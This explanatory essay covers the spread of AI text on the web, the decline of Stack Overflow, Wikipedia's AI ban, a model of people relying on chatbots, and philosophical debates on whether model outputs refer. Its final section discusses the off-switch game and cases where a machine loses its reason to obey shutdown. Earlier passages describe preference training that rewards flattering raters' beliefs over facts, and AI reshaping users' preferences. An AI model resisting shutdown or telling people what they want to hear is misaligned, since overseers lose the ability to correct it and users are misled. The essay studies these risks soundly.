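Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

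The correction works as follows. If a detector catches a share $d$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a share $e$ of human ones, and it flags a share $F$ of all pages, then the true share of AI pages is

$$\theta = \frac{F-e}{d-e}.$$

On English text, Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human pages. If it flagged 27% of English pages, the true share of AI-written pages would be $(0.27 - 0.045)/(0.725 - 0.045)$, or about 33%. The team measured the false-alarm rate on pages from before 2022, when hardly any text came from language models, and the catch rate on collections of text whose origin they knew. Their full model uses different error rates for different languages and also lets the false-alarm rate vary with page length and type of site.

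The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector on the English pages, but by their model's estimate it was hardly better than chance there, so the result depends mostly on one detector. They also acknowledge that, after 2022, a change in the detection rate would look much the same as a change in the amount of AI text.

The share varies a great deal from one part of the web to another:

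| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A site is central if many other central sites link to it. The most central group includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least central group consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central of the six groups account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. A notice about a footbridge closure at Tarn Mill would also most likely appear on sites in these two groups, along with much of the other rare information that closed loops lose first.

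These figures include pages whose facts came from people, such as a walking club's notice polished by a chatbot, so a developer who discarded all AI text would lose some new information. The detector would also make a poor filter. At the study's settings, it wrongly flagged 28.5% of the older pages that mixed English with another language, and it missed nearly two-thirds of AI text in languages other than English.

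### Why the estimates differ

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens, which left about 58% of the total. Pew explains that its team ran the detector on all the text on each page, chose a threshold that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and did not correct for detection errors.

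By a rough calculation, if the detector catches 72.5% of AI pages, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%. If all of those pages are among the 58% with enough text, they make up about 22% of that group, which is still 11 points below Visokay and colleagues' figure. Pew's stricter threshold presumably misses more AI pages than this calculation allows for, and menus and other standard text may make AI writing harder to detect.

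The highest figure, 50%, comes from the marketing agency Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which measured the share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the sample consists of news articles, blog posts and listicles, and the share has stayed near 50% for more than a year. The other two studies measured all pages in a snapshot, including old ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 pages contain AI text and people add 20 more, half of them with AI text. The overall share rises only to 17%. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, their figure rose from 10% to 35%, though only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code.

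If AI text made up a constant share of new pages, its overall share would normally rise ever more slowly, yet Visokay and colleagues found it rising faster. People may be publishing more pages than before, or AI text may be spreading on kinds of pages that Graphite didn't count, such as small-business sites.

### Questions on Stack Overflow

These percentages describe how people write, not how much they find out. Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, gives more direct evidence. Its answers often report what happened when someone ran the code, and developers have trained language models on them.

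Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. Beginners and experts both posted less, according to INET Oxford's *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow*. Users' ratings of the posts did not fall significantly, so good contributions disappeared along with poor ones. The decline was steeper for Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used programming languages.

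The site was already shrinking. Fernandez (2026), in *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026*, gives yearly totals from Stack Exchange's public database:

| Year | New questions | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | – |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −8% on average |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it can't explain the first decline. Poleg makes the same point in *Questions Humans Still Ask* with monthly counts, which peaked long before generative AI. If the number had kept falling by 8% a year after 2022, people would have asked about 1.05 million questions in 2025, almost ten times the actual number. That difference doesn't measure AI's effect alone, because a site that loses some of its users becomes less useful to the rest. The comparison with similar sites is better evidence that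 AI caused a decline, but it covers only the first six months. By July 2026 the monthly count had fallen to 1,442, 0.7% of its March 2014 peak, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

If a programmer asks a chatbot a question that Stack Overflow's archive already answers, later models miss no new information when the question isn't posted again. But the archive can't help when a new software tool fails in a way nobody has seen before, and whoever solves the problem may now have no reason to publish the solution.

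### Editing on Wikipedia

The evidence for Wikipedia is weaker. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, reasoned that ChatGPT should draw people away mainly from articles it can imitate. They took 2,206 popular and fairly recent articles, had GPT-3.5 write an article under each title, and split the originals into halves by how closely the imitation matched. They then compared how activity in each half changed after ChatGPT's release. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both halves equally.

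During their first six months online, articles that ChatGPT could imitate lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month relative to the others, but that estimate isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and there was no clear effect on edits for articles older than ten months. The gaps arose because activity on the other articles rose, while activity on those ChatGPT could imitate hardly changed. This suggests that some readers used ChatGPT instead, but it doesn't show that fewer people edit Wikipedia.

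*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024), an earlier comparison across languages, found no significant change in the number of Wikipedia editors for most languages. Five languages did show a change, but the study classed three of them, Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese, as languages where ChatGPT wasn't available, so something else probably caused the change in those three.

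Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, report a more dramatic shift. In their model, the number of articles $K$ changes at the rate

$$\dot K = \alpha_H H + \alpha_A\, Q\, g - \delta K,$$

where $H$ is the number of active editors, $Q$ the number of page views, $g$ the share of AI text that editors let through and $\delta$ the rate at which articles disappear. They fitted this equation to 33 months of data before ChatGPT's release and 33 months after. The human coefficient $\alpha_H$ fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient $\alpha_A$ rose from almost zero to 0.96.

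These coefficients are not shares of the text, and nobody counted the AI-written articles. Nettasinghe and Zhao used page views as a stand-in for people's use of AI. If new articles began to track page views more closely for any other reason, the change would appear in the equation as an effect of AI. The fit is consistent with AI replacing human work on Wikipedia but is poor evidence that it happened.

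One of their simulations also suggests that moderation might help. A stricter standard for accepting AI text kept the archive's quality from eroding, even though AI added articles at a higher rate than people did. Volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia have since gone further. On March 20, 2026, they accepted a ban on using language models to create articles, after reports about AI text had begun to overwhelm them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that the earlier guideline had banned only new articles that AI wrote from scratch. The new one also covers text in existing articles.

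Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reprints the ban's wording, which still lets editors use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and to translate articles from other languages. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that enforcement is difficult because some people write much as language models do. The ban may keep Wikipedia useful as a source of human text, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to write that text.

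### Why people might stop finding things out

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a population in which some people put effort into learning things for themselves and others avoid that effort by copying. When copying is rare, copiers do better than learners because most of the people they imitate have up-to-date knowledge. As copying spreads, copiers more often imitate other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date. Copying stops spreading once copiers do no better than learners. At that point the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

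Le, whose experiments with changing facts assumed a supply of fresh text, uses the paradox to ask where that supply comes from. Suppose each walker needs to know whether some footbridge is open. A share $h$ of them go and look, and they are always right. The rest ask a chatbot, which is right with probability $a$. Everyone then writes down what they believe, and the next chatbot trains on that text plus a share $s$ that the current chatbot wrote. The fresh fraction is $f=(1-s)h$, because only those who looked contribute anything new. If each bridge opens or closes with probability $u$ before the next chatbot comes into use, and copying is perfect, then

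$$a_{t+1}=(1-u)\left[f+(1-f)\,a_t\right].$$

Let a right answer be worth 1, a visit cost 0.3 and a question to the chatbot cost nothing. Going to look is then worth 0.70, and asking is worth $a$. With $u=0.05$ and $s=0.3$, the chatbot's long-run accuracy depends on how many people look:

| Share who look | Chatbot's accuracy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 | Ask |
| 50% | 0.87 | Ask |
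| 30% | 0.80 | Ask |
| 18% | 0.70 | Equal |
| 10% | 0.57 | Look |
| 5% | 0.40 | Look |

If many people look, the chatbot is accurate and it pays to stop looking. If few do, the chatbot is so unreliable that it pays to start again. The population settles where the two choices are worth the same, so the chatbot's accuracy is $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of looking. The fresh fraction at that point is

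$$f^*=\frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}=\frac{0.05\times0.7}{0.3\times0.95}\approx0.12.$$

People write only 70% of the text, so about 18% of them must look for themselves. The average payoff is 0.70, the same as without the chatbot.

In this model, better training can't make the chatbot more reliable in the long run, because people would respond by looking less. A larger share of machine-written text doesn't change its accuracy either, but more people have to look. If the chatbot writes 60% of the text instead of 30%, about 31% of people must look. If it writes more than about 88%, asking it is worth less than 0.70 even when everyone else looks, so nobody has a reason to use it.

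The 18% is close to a best case. If copied text keeps only 90% of the facts intact, the same reasoning gives 41%, and some people must then keep looking even if no bridge ever opens or closes. In Le's simulation, each person writes about one fact at random, so some facts get no human report in a given round, which raises the 18% to about 28%. If the chatbot settles conflicting reports by always giving the majority answer, one new report that a bridge has closed has no effect until enough others agree, and the fresh fraction has to be 0.32 instead of 0.12.

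### Unequal costs and cheap checking

The strict paradox holds only if everyone faces the same cost of looking. Someone who lives beside the Tarn Mill bridge can look out of the window, while a visitor might have to drive for an hour. When Le spreads the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, keeping the average at 0.3, the chatbot's accuracy settles at 0.81 and the average payoff at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a chatbot. People whose cost is below 0.19, just under a third of the population, keep looking. They gain nothing from the chatbot, though everyone else's answers depend on them. The people with the highest costs gain the most.

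People can also ask the chatbot and then check its answer, perhaps by phoning the café next to the bridge, and go to look only if the answer is wrong. If checking costs 0.05, the average payoff rises to 0.93. People who check write down the truth, so they keep the next chatbot accurate too. This outcome is stable as long as checking costs less than $c(1-c)$, which is 0.21 here. Le concludes that tools for checking an answer against its source would help individual users and also improve the models that train on what those users write.

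That conclusion depends on users continuing to check the chatbot's answers. With 30% of the text machine-written, Le's formulas imply that about 98% of people must check for the chatbot to be right 93% of the time. People in the model still check at that accuracy because they always choose whatever benefits them most. Real users may well stop checking long before the chatbot becomes that accurate.

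Le derived these results and confirmed them by simulating the same model, but nobody has tested them on real users. The model also leaves out most of the reasons people learn things. A walker who finds the chain across the steps may only have wanted a walk, and Lyu and colleagues note that Wikipedia's contributors act partly from intrinsic motives and a sense of reciprocity. Such people would keep supplying knowledge even if they had more to gain from asking a chatbot. The decline of Stack Overflow fits the prediction that people ask a machine when doing so takes little effort, but it doesn't show that they have stopped solving new problems.

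Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2026) reached a similar result by simulation. In Le's summary, Rogers' paradox persists when people can also learn from an AI that tracks the population's average, and disappears when they can override the AI and learn afresh after it fails. The simulation did not include models that train on other models' output. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) are more pessimistic than Le, who finds that people at worst break even. In their model, the benefit of AI declines as more people use it, and welfare can end up lower than before AI existed.

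Peterson (2024) argues that reliance on AI narrows what the public knows, and calls this "knowledge collapse." Knowledge collapse and model collapse need not occur together. A developer could protect its models by keeping an excellent archive of human text, while the public came to rely on the few answers those models usually give.

### Knowledge that leaves public view

One reply is that the knowledge has moved. Programmers who used to post on Stack Overflow still fix bugs, but the fixes are now recorded in chatbot conversations or coding agents' logs. Vincent and Pham (2026), in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, suspect that people's total effort may be growing. Most people who used Stack Overflow only read it, whereas almost everyone who uses a coding agent produces data. A log can also contain more information than a forum post, because it records the commands the agent ran and their results.

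Vincent and Pham distinguish how much effort people put into knowledge from where the results end up. Anyone could download Stack Exchange's data and train on it, but only the company that runs a coding agent, and perhaps the user, has the agent's logs. They call this a "quasi-enclosure", since the company can keep the data private while the public still benefits from it through cheap or free models. They describe today's AI services as club goods sold at a loss. A club good is one whose owner can exclude people from it, but one person's use doesn't reduce another's. The owners could raise prices, restrict access or withdraw a model at any time, and the knowledge in the logs would then no longer reach the public.

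This is an argument and not a measurement. Outsiders can't count the useful discoveries in private logs, so they can't check whether the logs make up for the 1.2 million questions a year that Stack Overflow lost between 2022 and 2025. Privacy also keeps other people from correcting a wrong answer, as they can on a public site. Only one user sees the answer in a private chat, and that user may not know enough to notice the mistake.

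OpenAI trains on conversations when users allow it, and Cursor trains on its own users' reactions, but a new competitor has no users to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the companies that started early. Suppose a walker tells one company's chatbot about the chain at Tarn Mill. That company's next model may learn that the bridge is shut, but other companies and the council responsible for the bridge can't see the message. Another company might still learn the fact if it appears in the first chatbot's output. Vincent and Pham favour more research on this kind of learning between models, and rules that give the people who supply data some control over its use.

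Developers also buy human data by paying experts to write examples and licensing text from publishers. Wikipedia's parent organisation runs a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, through which technology companies can support the site. Vincent and Pham trace the service to an earlier version of the same problem, when Google began answering searches with text from Wikipedia without credit. Such reuse can harm Wikipedia by reducing visits, which bring in new volunteers and donations. They cite Wikimedia's report of an 8% fall in human page views.

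Payment can change the incentives in Le's model. If a developer covered part of the cost of looking, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 for everyone, the chatbot's accuracy would settle at 0.90 instead of 0.70. But that would require about 68% of people to look, and the developer would have to pay all of them, including those who would have looked anyway. A real developer would pay a few experts to investigate questions that many customers ask. Few customers will ever ask about the bridge at Tarn Mill, so the developer will probably still depend on someone who happens to walk past it and mentions the chain.

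## Whether conversation gives a model's words meaning

Suppose a walker tells a chatbot about the chain at Tarn Mill, and a later model, trained on that conversation, tells someone else that the bridge is shut. The sentence helps the reader, but philosophers disagree about whether the model's word "bridge" refers to bridges or only seems to because readers already know what it means. This is the problem of referential grounding. Conversation might help solve it, or might only help people and models understand each other.

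### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If a person who can't read Chinese has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, each entry leads only to more Chinese words. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that the person still wouldn't know Chinese even if they learned to match inputs to outputs so well that an outsider noticed nothing wrong. Harnad argued that a computer program handles symbols by their shape alone, and that rules linking symbols to other symbols don't link any of them to the world. He concluded that the program's symbols mean something only to the people who interpret them.

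His solution was to connect some basic symbols to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Text contains only the expressions, so they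 conclude that a system trained on text alone can't learn the relation.

Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. The octopus in the story had overheard only two people, while a language model trains on text by many people who have met bears or studied them. The story is therefore a poor guide to what models can do, but their good advice doesn't refute the argument about meaning, since a large enough dictionary might produce the same advice. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that whether a model's words have meaning depends on which kind of meaning is at issue. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model's representations are meaningless unless something connects them to the world indirectly. Philosophers have proposed two such connections, the history of the words and the history of the model's training.

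### Reference through a community's history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) starts with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has made a claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which is false because Gödel proved this.

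Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference. Suppose he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. Everything he believes about Peano then fits Gödel better, yet he still refers to Peano when he uses the name. According to externalism, a theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, this is because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. People can also rely on experts to determine what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches by "beech", and says something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech.

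Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The words in a model's training text have histories, which could make the model's own words refer even if it has no access to those histories. Bender and Koller asked whether a model could *learn* what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words *do* refer, so their positions don't directly contradict each other.

If they are right, reference is much harder to lose than accuracy. After ten generations of a closed loop, a model might have every fact about the Tarn Mill bridge wrong, but its claims would still be about that bridge, because the name would trace back to people who used it. A bridge name that a model made up would refer to nothing, however many later models repeated it.

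The argument works only if a model belongs to the linguistic community or has some other suitable link to it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, though they count the ordinary linguistic interactions of models like ChatGPT in those models' favour. They cite Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that, under externalism, chatbots' words refer but those of plain language models do not. If he is right, conversation matters a great deal to whether a model's words refer. They also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models are outside the community but that their words refer anyway, because the models are sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

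*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model lacks the intentions that meaning requires. The same expression can refer to different things on different occasions, and the paper contends that only the speaker's intention can settle which one is meant. It argues that models are trained throughout to predict tokens, so if they intend anything, they intend to predict tokens. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that reference can't require much reflection, since children refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community. They suggest that an implicit intention to use a word as others do might be enough, and they think whether models have one is unsettled.

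### Training that gives internal states a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference inside the model. They adapt teleosemantics, a family of theories that explains meaning through biological function. On these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and exists because carrying that information was useful. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges because evolution selected them for detecting edges. The second condition also makes error possible, because a cell that fires when there is no edge has failed at its function.

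Language models meet the information condition indirectly, through people who have dealt with the world and written about it. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is just as indirect, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

The selection condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards only a match with the training text, whatever the world is like. Preference training can also reward truthfulness. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges pick the more truthful of two answers, and training favours their choices. The internal states that persist through this training do so partly because they carry information about the facts. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws the same contrast between human feedback,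 which tends to select against an inappropriate answer *because* it is inappropriate, and pretraining, which selects against improbable text.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a relatively minor stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate, since simple animals have meaningful internal states and an impressive system might have none. They also accept that if an untrained model by chance had the same parameters as a trained one, its identical answers would refer to nothing, because its states would have no history.

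They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining may sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in records of Othello games, developed internal states that encode the position on the board. When researchers altered these states to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. But Othello has a few exact rules that limit which move can come next, while ordinary text about footbridges has no such rules for what comes next.

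### Whether a user's approval is the right standard

The argument from preference training depends on why the judges prefer one answer to another. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers about footbridges, and their own beliefs are right in 950 cases. A model whose answers always match the facts wins 950 comparisons, while one whose answers always match the judges' beliefs wins all 1,000. Training therefore favours matching the judges' beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues more generally that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward human beliefs.

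One reply is that people's beliefs about a bridge usually depend on the bridge, so a state that tracks the beliefs also carries information about the bridge. In a similar case from biology, a frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, and philosophers have long argued over whether its visual system represents flies or small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand a perfectly definite answer, because talk of representation is meant to explain behaviour.

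But the two descriptions predict different behaviour when belief and fact differ, which happens often for chatbots. Users gave hearts to farewells, so Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye for no reason, though nothing about the world made those farewells correct. Users' approval is the right kind of standard only when it depends on the facts, as when a walker reports the next day that the bridge was shut. The theory doesn't require approval, because a test suite or a measuring instrument can also select for states that track something outside the text, without relying on a rater's beliefs. Preference training therefore matters to the argument as an early and familiar way to introduce such a standard, and ordinary thumbs-up ratings are a weak version of that standard.

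Another worry is that the theory sets too low a standard for meaning. In a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Under the theory, such states could count as representations without implying understanding, just as cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why referential grounding matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

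### Whether meaning requires perception or action

Harnad denies that conversation can give a text-only model's words meaning. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a dialogue on his blog, he accepts that people learn most words indirectly, through other words. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. But a person has to learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they refer to. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they already have enough words grounded in their own experience. A text-only model has none, so it remains in what Harnad calls the "dictionary-go-round", where words are defined only by other words. He thinks a robot might escape if it learned to recognise and handle things for itself about as well as a person does.

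On this view a longer conversation doesn't help, because if the octopus asked the islander what a bear is, it would only get more words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that sensory input doesn't solve the problem by itself, because linking a word to an image only connects two representations, and something still has to connect the image to the world. They consider CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for reference because its training rewards only the matching. They also cite SayCan, which used a language model to give instructions to a robot but never changed the language model in response to the robot's successes and failures. Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, train on images, words and movements together, so some of their internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind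 of training can strengthen reference but isn't required for it.

Mandelkern and Linzen test the requirement with an imaginary person, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that he can answer with his thoughts. If he learned to converse normally and wrote "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably say he had joined their linguistic community. Harnad would have to say that Izzy's words mean something to other people but not to him.

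I doubt more examples could settle this, because the two sides want to explain different things. Harnad, who says he doesn't know what "intrinsic meaning" is, asks what words mean *to* the system that uses them, while the others ask what the words are about. A model's sentence about Tarn Mill could refer to the bridge through the history of the name and still mean nothing to the model.

### How people confirm that they understand each other

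Even if a chatbot's words refer to something, its user may misunderstand them. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people handle possible misunderstandings in conversation. To establish common ground, people need evidence that they have understood each other, which a listener can give by nodding, saying "OK" or giving a relevant answer. The amount of evidence they need depends on their purpose. People often repeat a phone number back digit by digit, but they rarely do this with a comment about the weather. Both parties try to keep their combined effort low, so a quick question is worthwhile when it prevents a long correction.

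Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models do this. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the person's message and GPT-3.5's. The table shows the percentage of messages in each category, with the figure for people first.

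| | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues found that models produced on average 77.5% fewer such acts than people, but the gap varied a lot. GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as the teachers did, though rarely at the same points in the conversation.

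They blame preference training for part of the gap, but their evidence is mixed. In a comparison of two versions of the model Mistral, preference training reduced follow-up questions from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. For all three, agreement with people about when to use them fell. Instructing a model to use them more can also overshoot. With such a prompt, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its emotional-support messages.

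*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their messages, and users did so in 6% of theirs. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. But users and assistants have different roles, so a better comparison is with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. Those assistants also clarified only 2% of the time, though their tasks were narrower.

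The larger difference was that the models instead gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the models or reworded their own requests in about 23% of messages, compared with 7% when the assistant was human. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had done so. Among people with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with another attempt at a recent request.

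These figures describe models from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may ask more questions. Asking more wouldn't necessarily be better, as Cursor found when its coding model learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Shaikh and colleagues therefore built Rifts, a test of about 1,800 real requests on which a model has to ask questions only when needed. Most leading models of the time did poorly.

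### "The blue one"

Suppose Tarn Mill has two bridges, a footbridge with blue railings and a road bridge with a blue sign. A walker asks a chatbot, "Is the blue one open?", meaning the footbridge. The chatbot has just read a notice about the road bridge and answers, "Yes, it's open." If the chatbot's words refer at all, they refer to the road bridge, and its answer is true. But the walker takes the answer to be about the footbridge and sets off, so reference has succeeded without mutual understanding.

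A user and a chatbot can also agree on which thing they mean when that thing doesn't exist. Suppose the chatbot suggests a walking route over "the blue bridge at Heron Weir", which it has made up. The walker asks whether that is the one after the second stile, the chatbot says yes, and they agree to call it "the blue one". As far as conversation can establish, each now knows which bridge the other means. Checking that they understood each other gave neither of them any reason to doubt that the bridge existed.

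Asking "Do you mean the footbridge with the blue railings?" would have prevented the first mistake, but only a map or someone who had been there could have prevented the second.

The example also shows a limit to the argument from history. "Tarn Mill" already has a history of use that ties it to one place before the model uses it, but what "the blue one" refers to depends on the people using it and what they have just been discussing. The objection about intentions is stronger here, because if the chatbot intends nothing, it is unclear what besides the notice the chatbot had just read could make its "it" refer to one bridge and not the other.

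### What a stored transcript leaves out

A transcript contains names with their histories, so if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model doesn't need live conversation for those names to refer. But it can't ask a transcript questions. In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had one person describe abstract shapes so that another could put them in order, while others listened. The listeners heard every word but placed fewer shapes correctly than the person taking part, who could object to a description that made no sense or ask for a better one. A model that trains on old conversations is in the listeners' position, as was the octopus before it cut the cable.

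In a live conversation, a chatbot that can't tell which of two bridges a walker means can ask, and the walker may be the only one who knows. It can also ask for new evidence. If the walker is standing at Tarn Mill, the chatbot can ask whether there is a chain across the steps, and the walker can look. An old transcript contains only the observations that somebody happened to mention.

The answer can help later models only if someone records it in a form that an outsider can understand. The walker may glance at the steps and type, "Yes, that one's shut." The chatbot's earlier question makes clear which bridge the walker means. A model trained on the message without that question, or without the photograph the walker sent, learns only that something was shut.

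## How researchers picture the long-run relationship between people and AI

People can tell a chatbot things it doesn't know, such as which local bridge is shut. Researchers disagree about how long people will have anything to add once AI systems are more capable than people, and about whether having something to add would give people any say in what those systems do.

### People as the source of information about goals

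In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the idea that a machine may not know what people want from it, however much it knows about the world. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. These machines start out unsure what the preferences are and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. The mathematical version is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

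Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such a machine would let a person overrule it. Let $U$ be the value of an action to people, which the machine can only estimate. The machine can act, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and let a person allow or block it. If the person always judges correctly, leaving the decision to them beats the machine's own best choice by

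$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only when the machine is already sure whether the action would help or harm.

For example, a machine that maintains footpaths could cut back the brambles at Tarn Mill. Cutting is worth 6 to local people if they want a clear path, but −10 if they were hoping to pick the blackberries. Asking them first subtracts 0.5, because somebody has to take the time to answer.

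| Machine's confidence that people want a clear path | Value of cutting without asking | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

At 75% confidence, asking doubles the expected value. Above 95%, the machine does better by cutting the brambles without asking. Unreliable answers lower that threshold, to about 89% if people answer wrongly one time in ten.

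The machine's uncertainty keeps people involved, but a good learner becomes less uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it thinks people can tell it, a person's attempt to stop it no longer gives it a reason to stop. This does little harm if the machine is right about what people want, but it could be certain and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programmer's mistake about the range of possible preferences removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the designers of the path machine never thought of blackberries, it would have no reason to ask about them.

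People's preferences also change, which should give the machine a reason to keep asking about them, but the machine may itself cause some of those changes. Hannah Rose Kirk of the Oxford Internet Institute told Communications of the ACM that AI systems "actively shape and influence our preferences over time". A machine scored on people's satisfaction could do well by persuading them that they never wanted something it failed to provide.

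Russell doesn't regard the problem as solved. In a short discussion of machines that design their own successors, quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he writes that researchers are "only just beginning" to understand how to analyse even the simplest real decision-making systems.

### People as supervisors with AI assistants

It doesn't help people much to know what they want if they can't tell whether a machine has delivered it. Few councillors, for example, could judge a 400-page design for a new footbridge. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise work they couldn't evaluate unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. The AI systems reduce the question to something a person can check, and people set the standard and make the final judgment.

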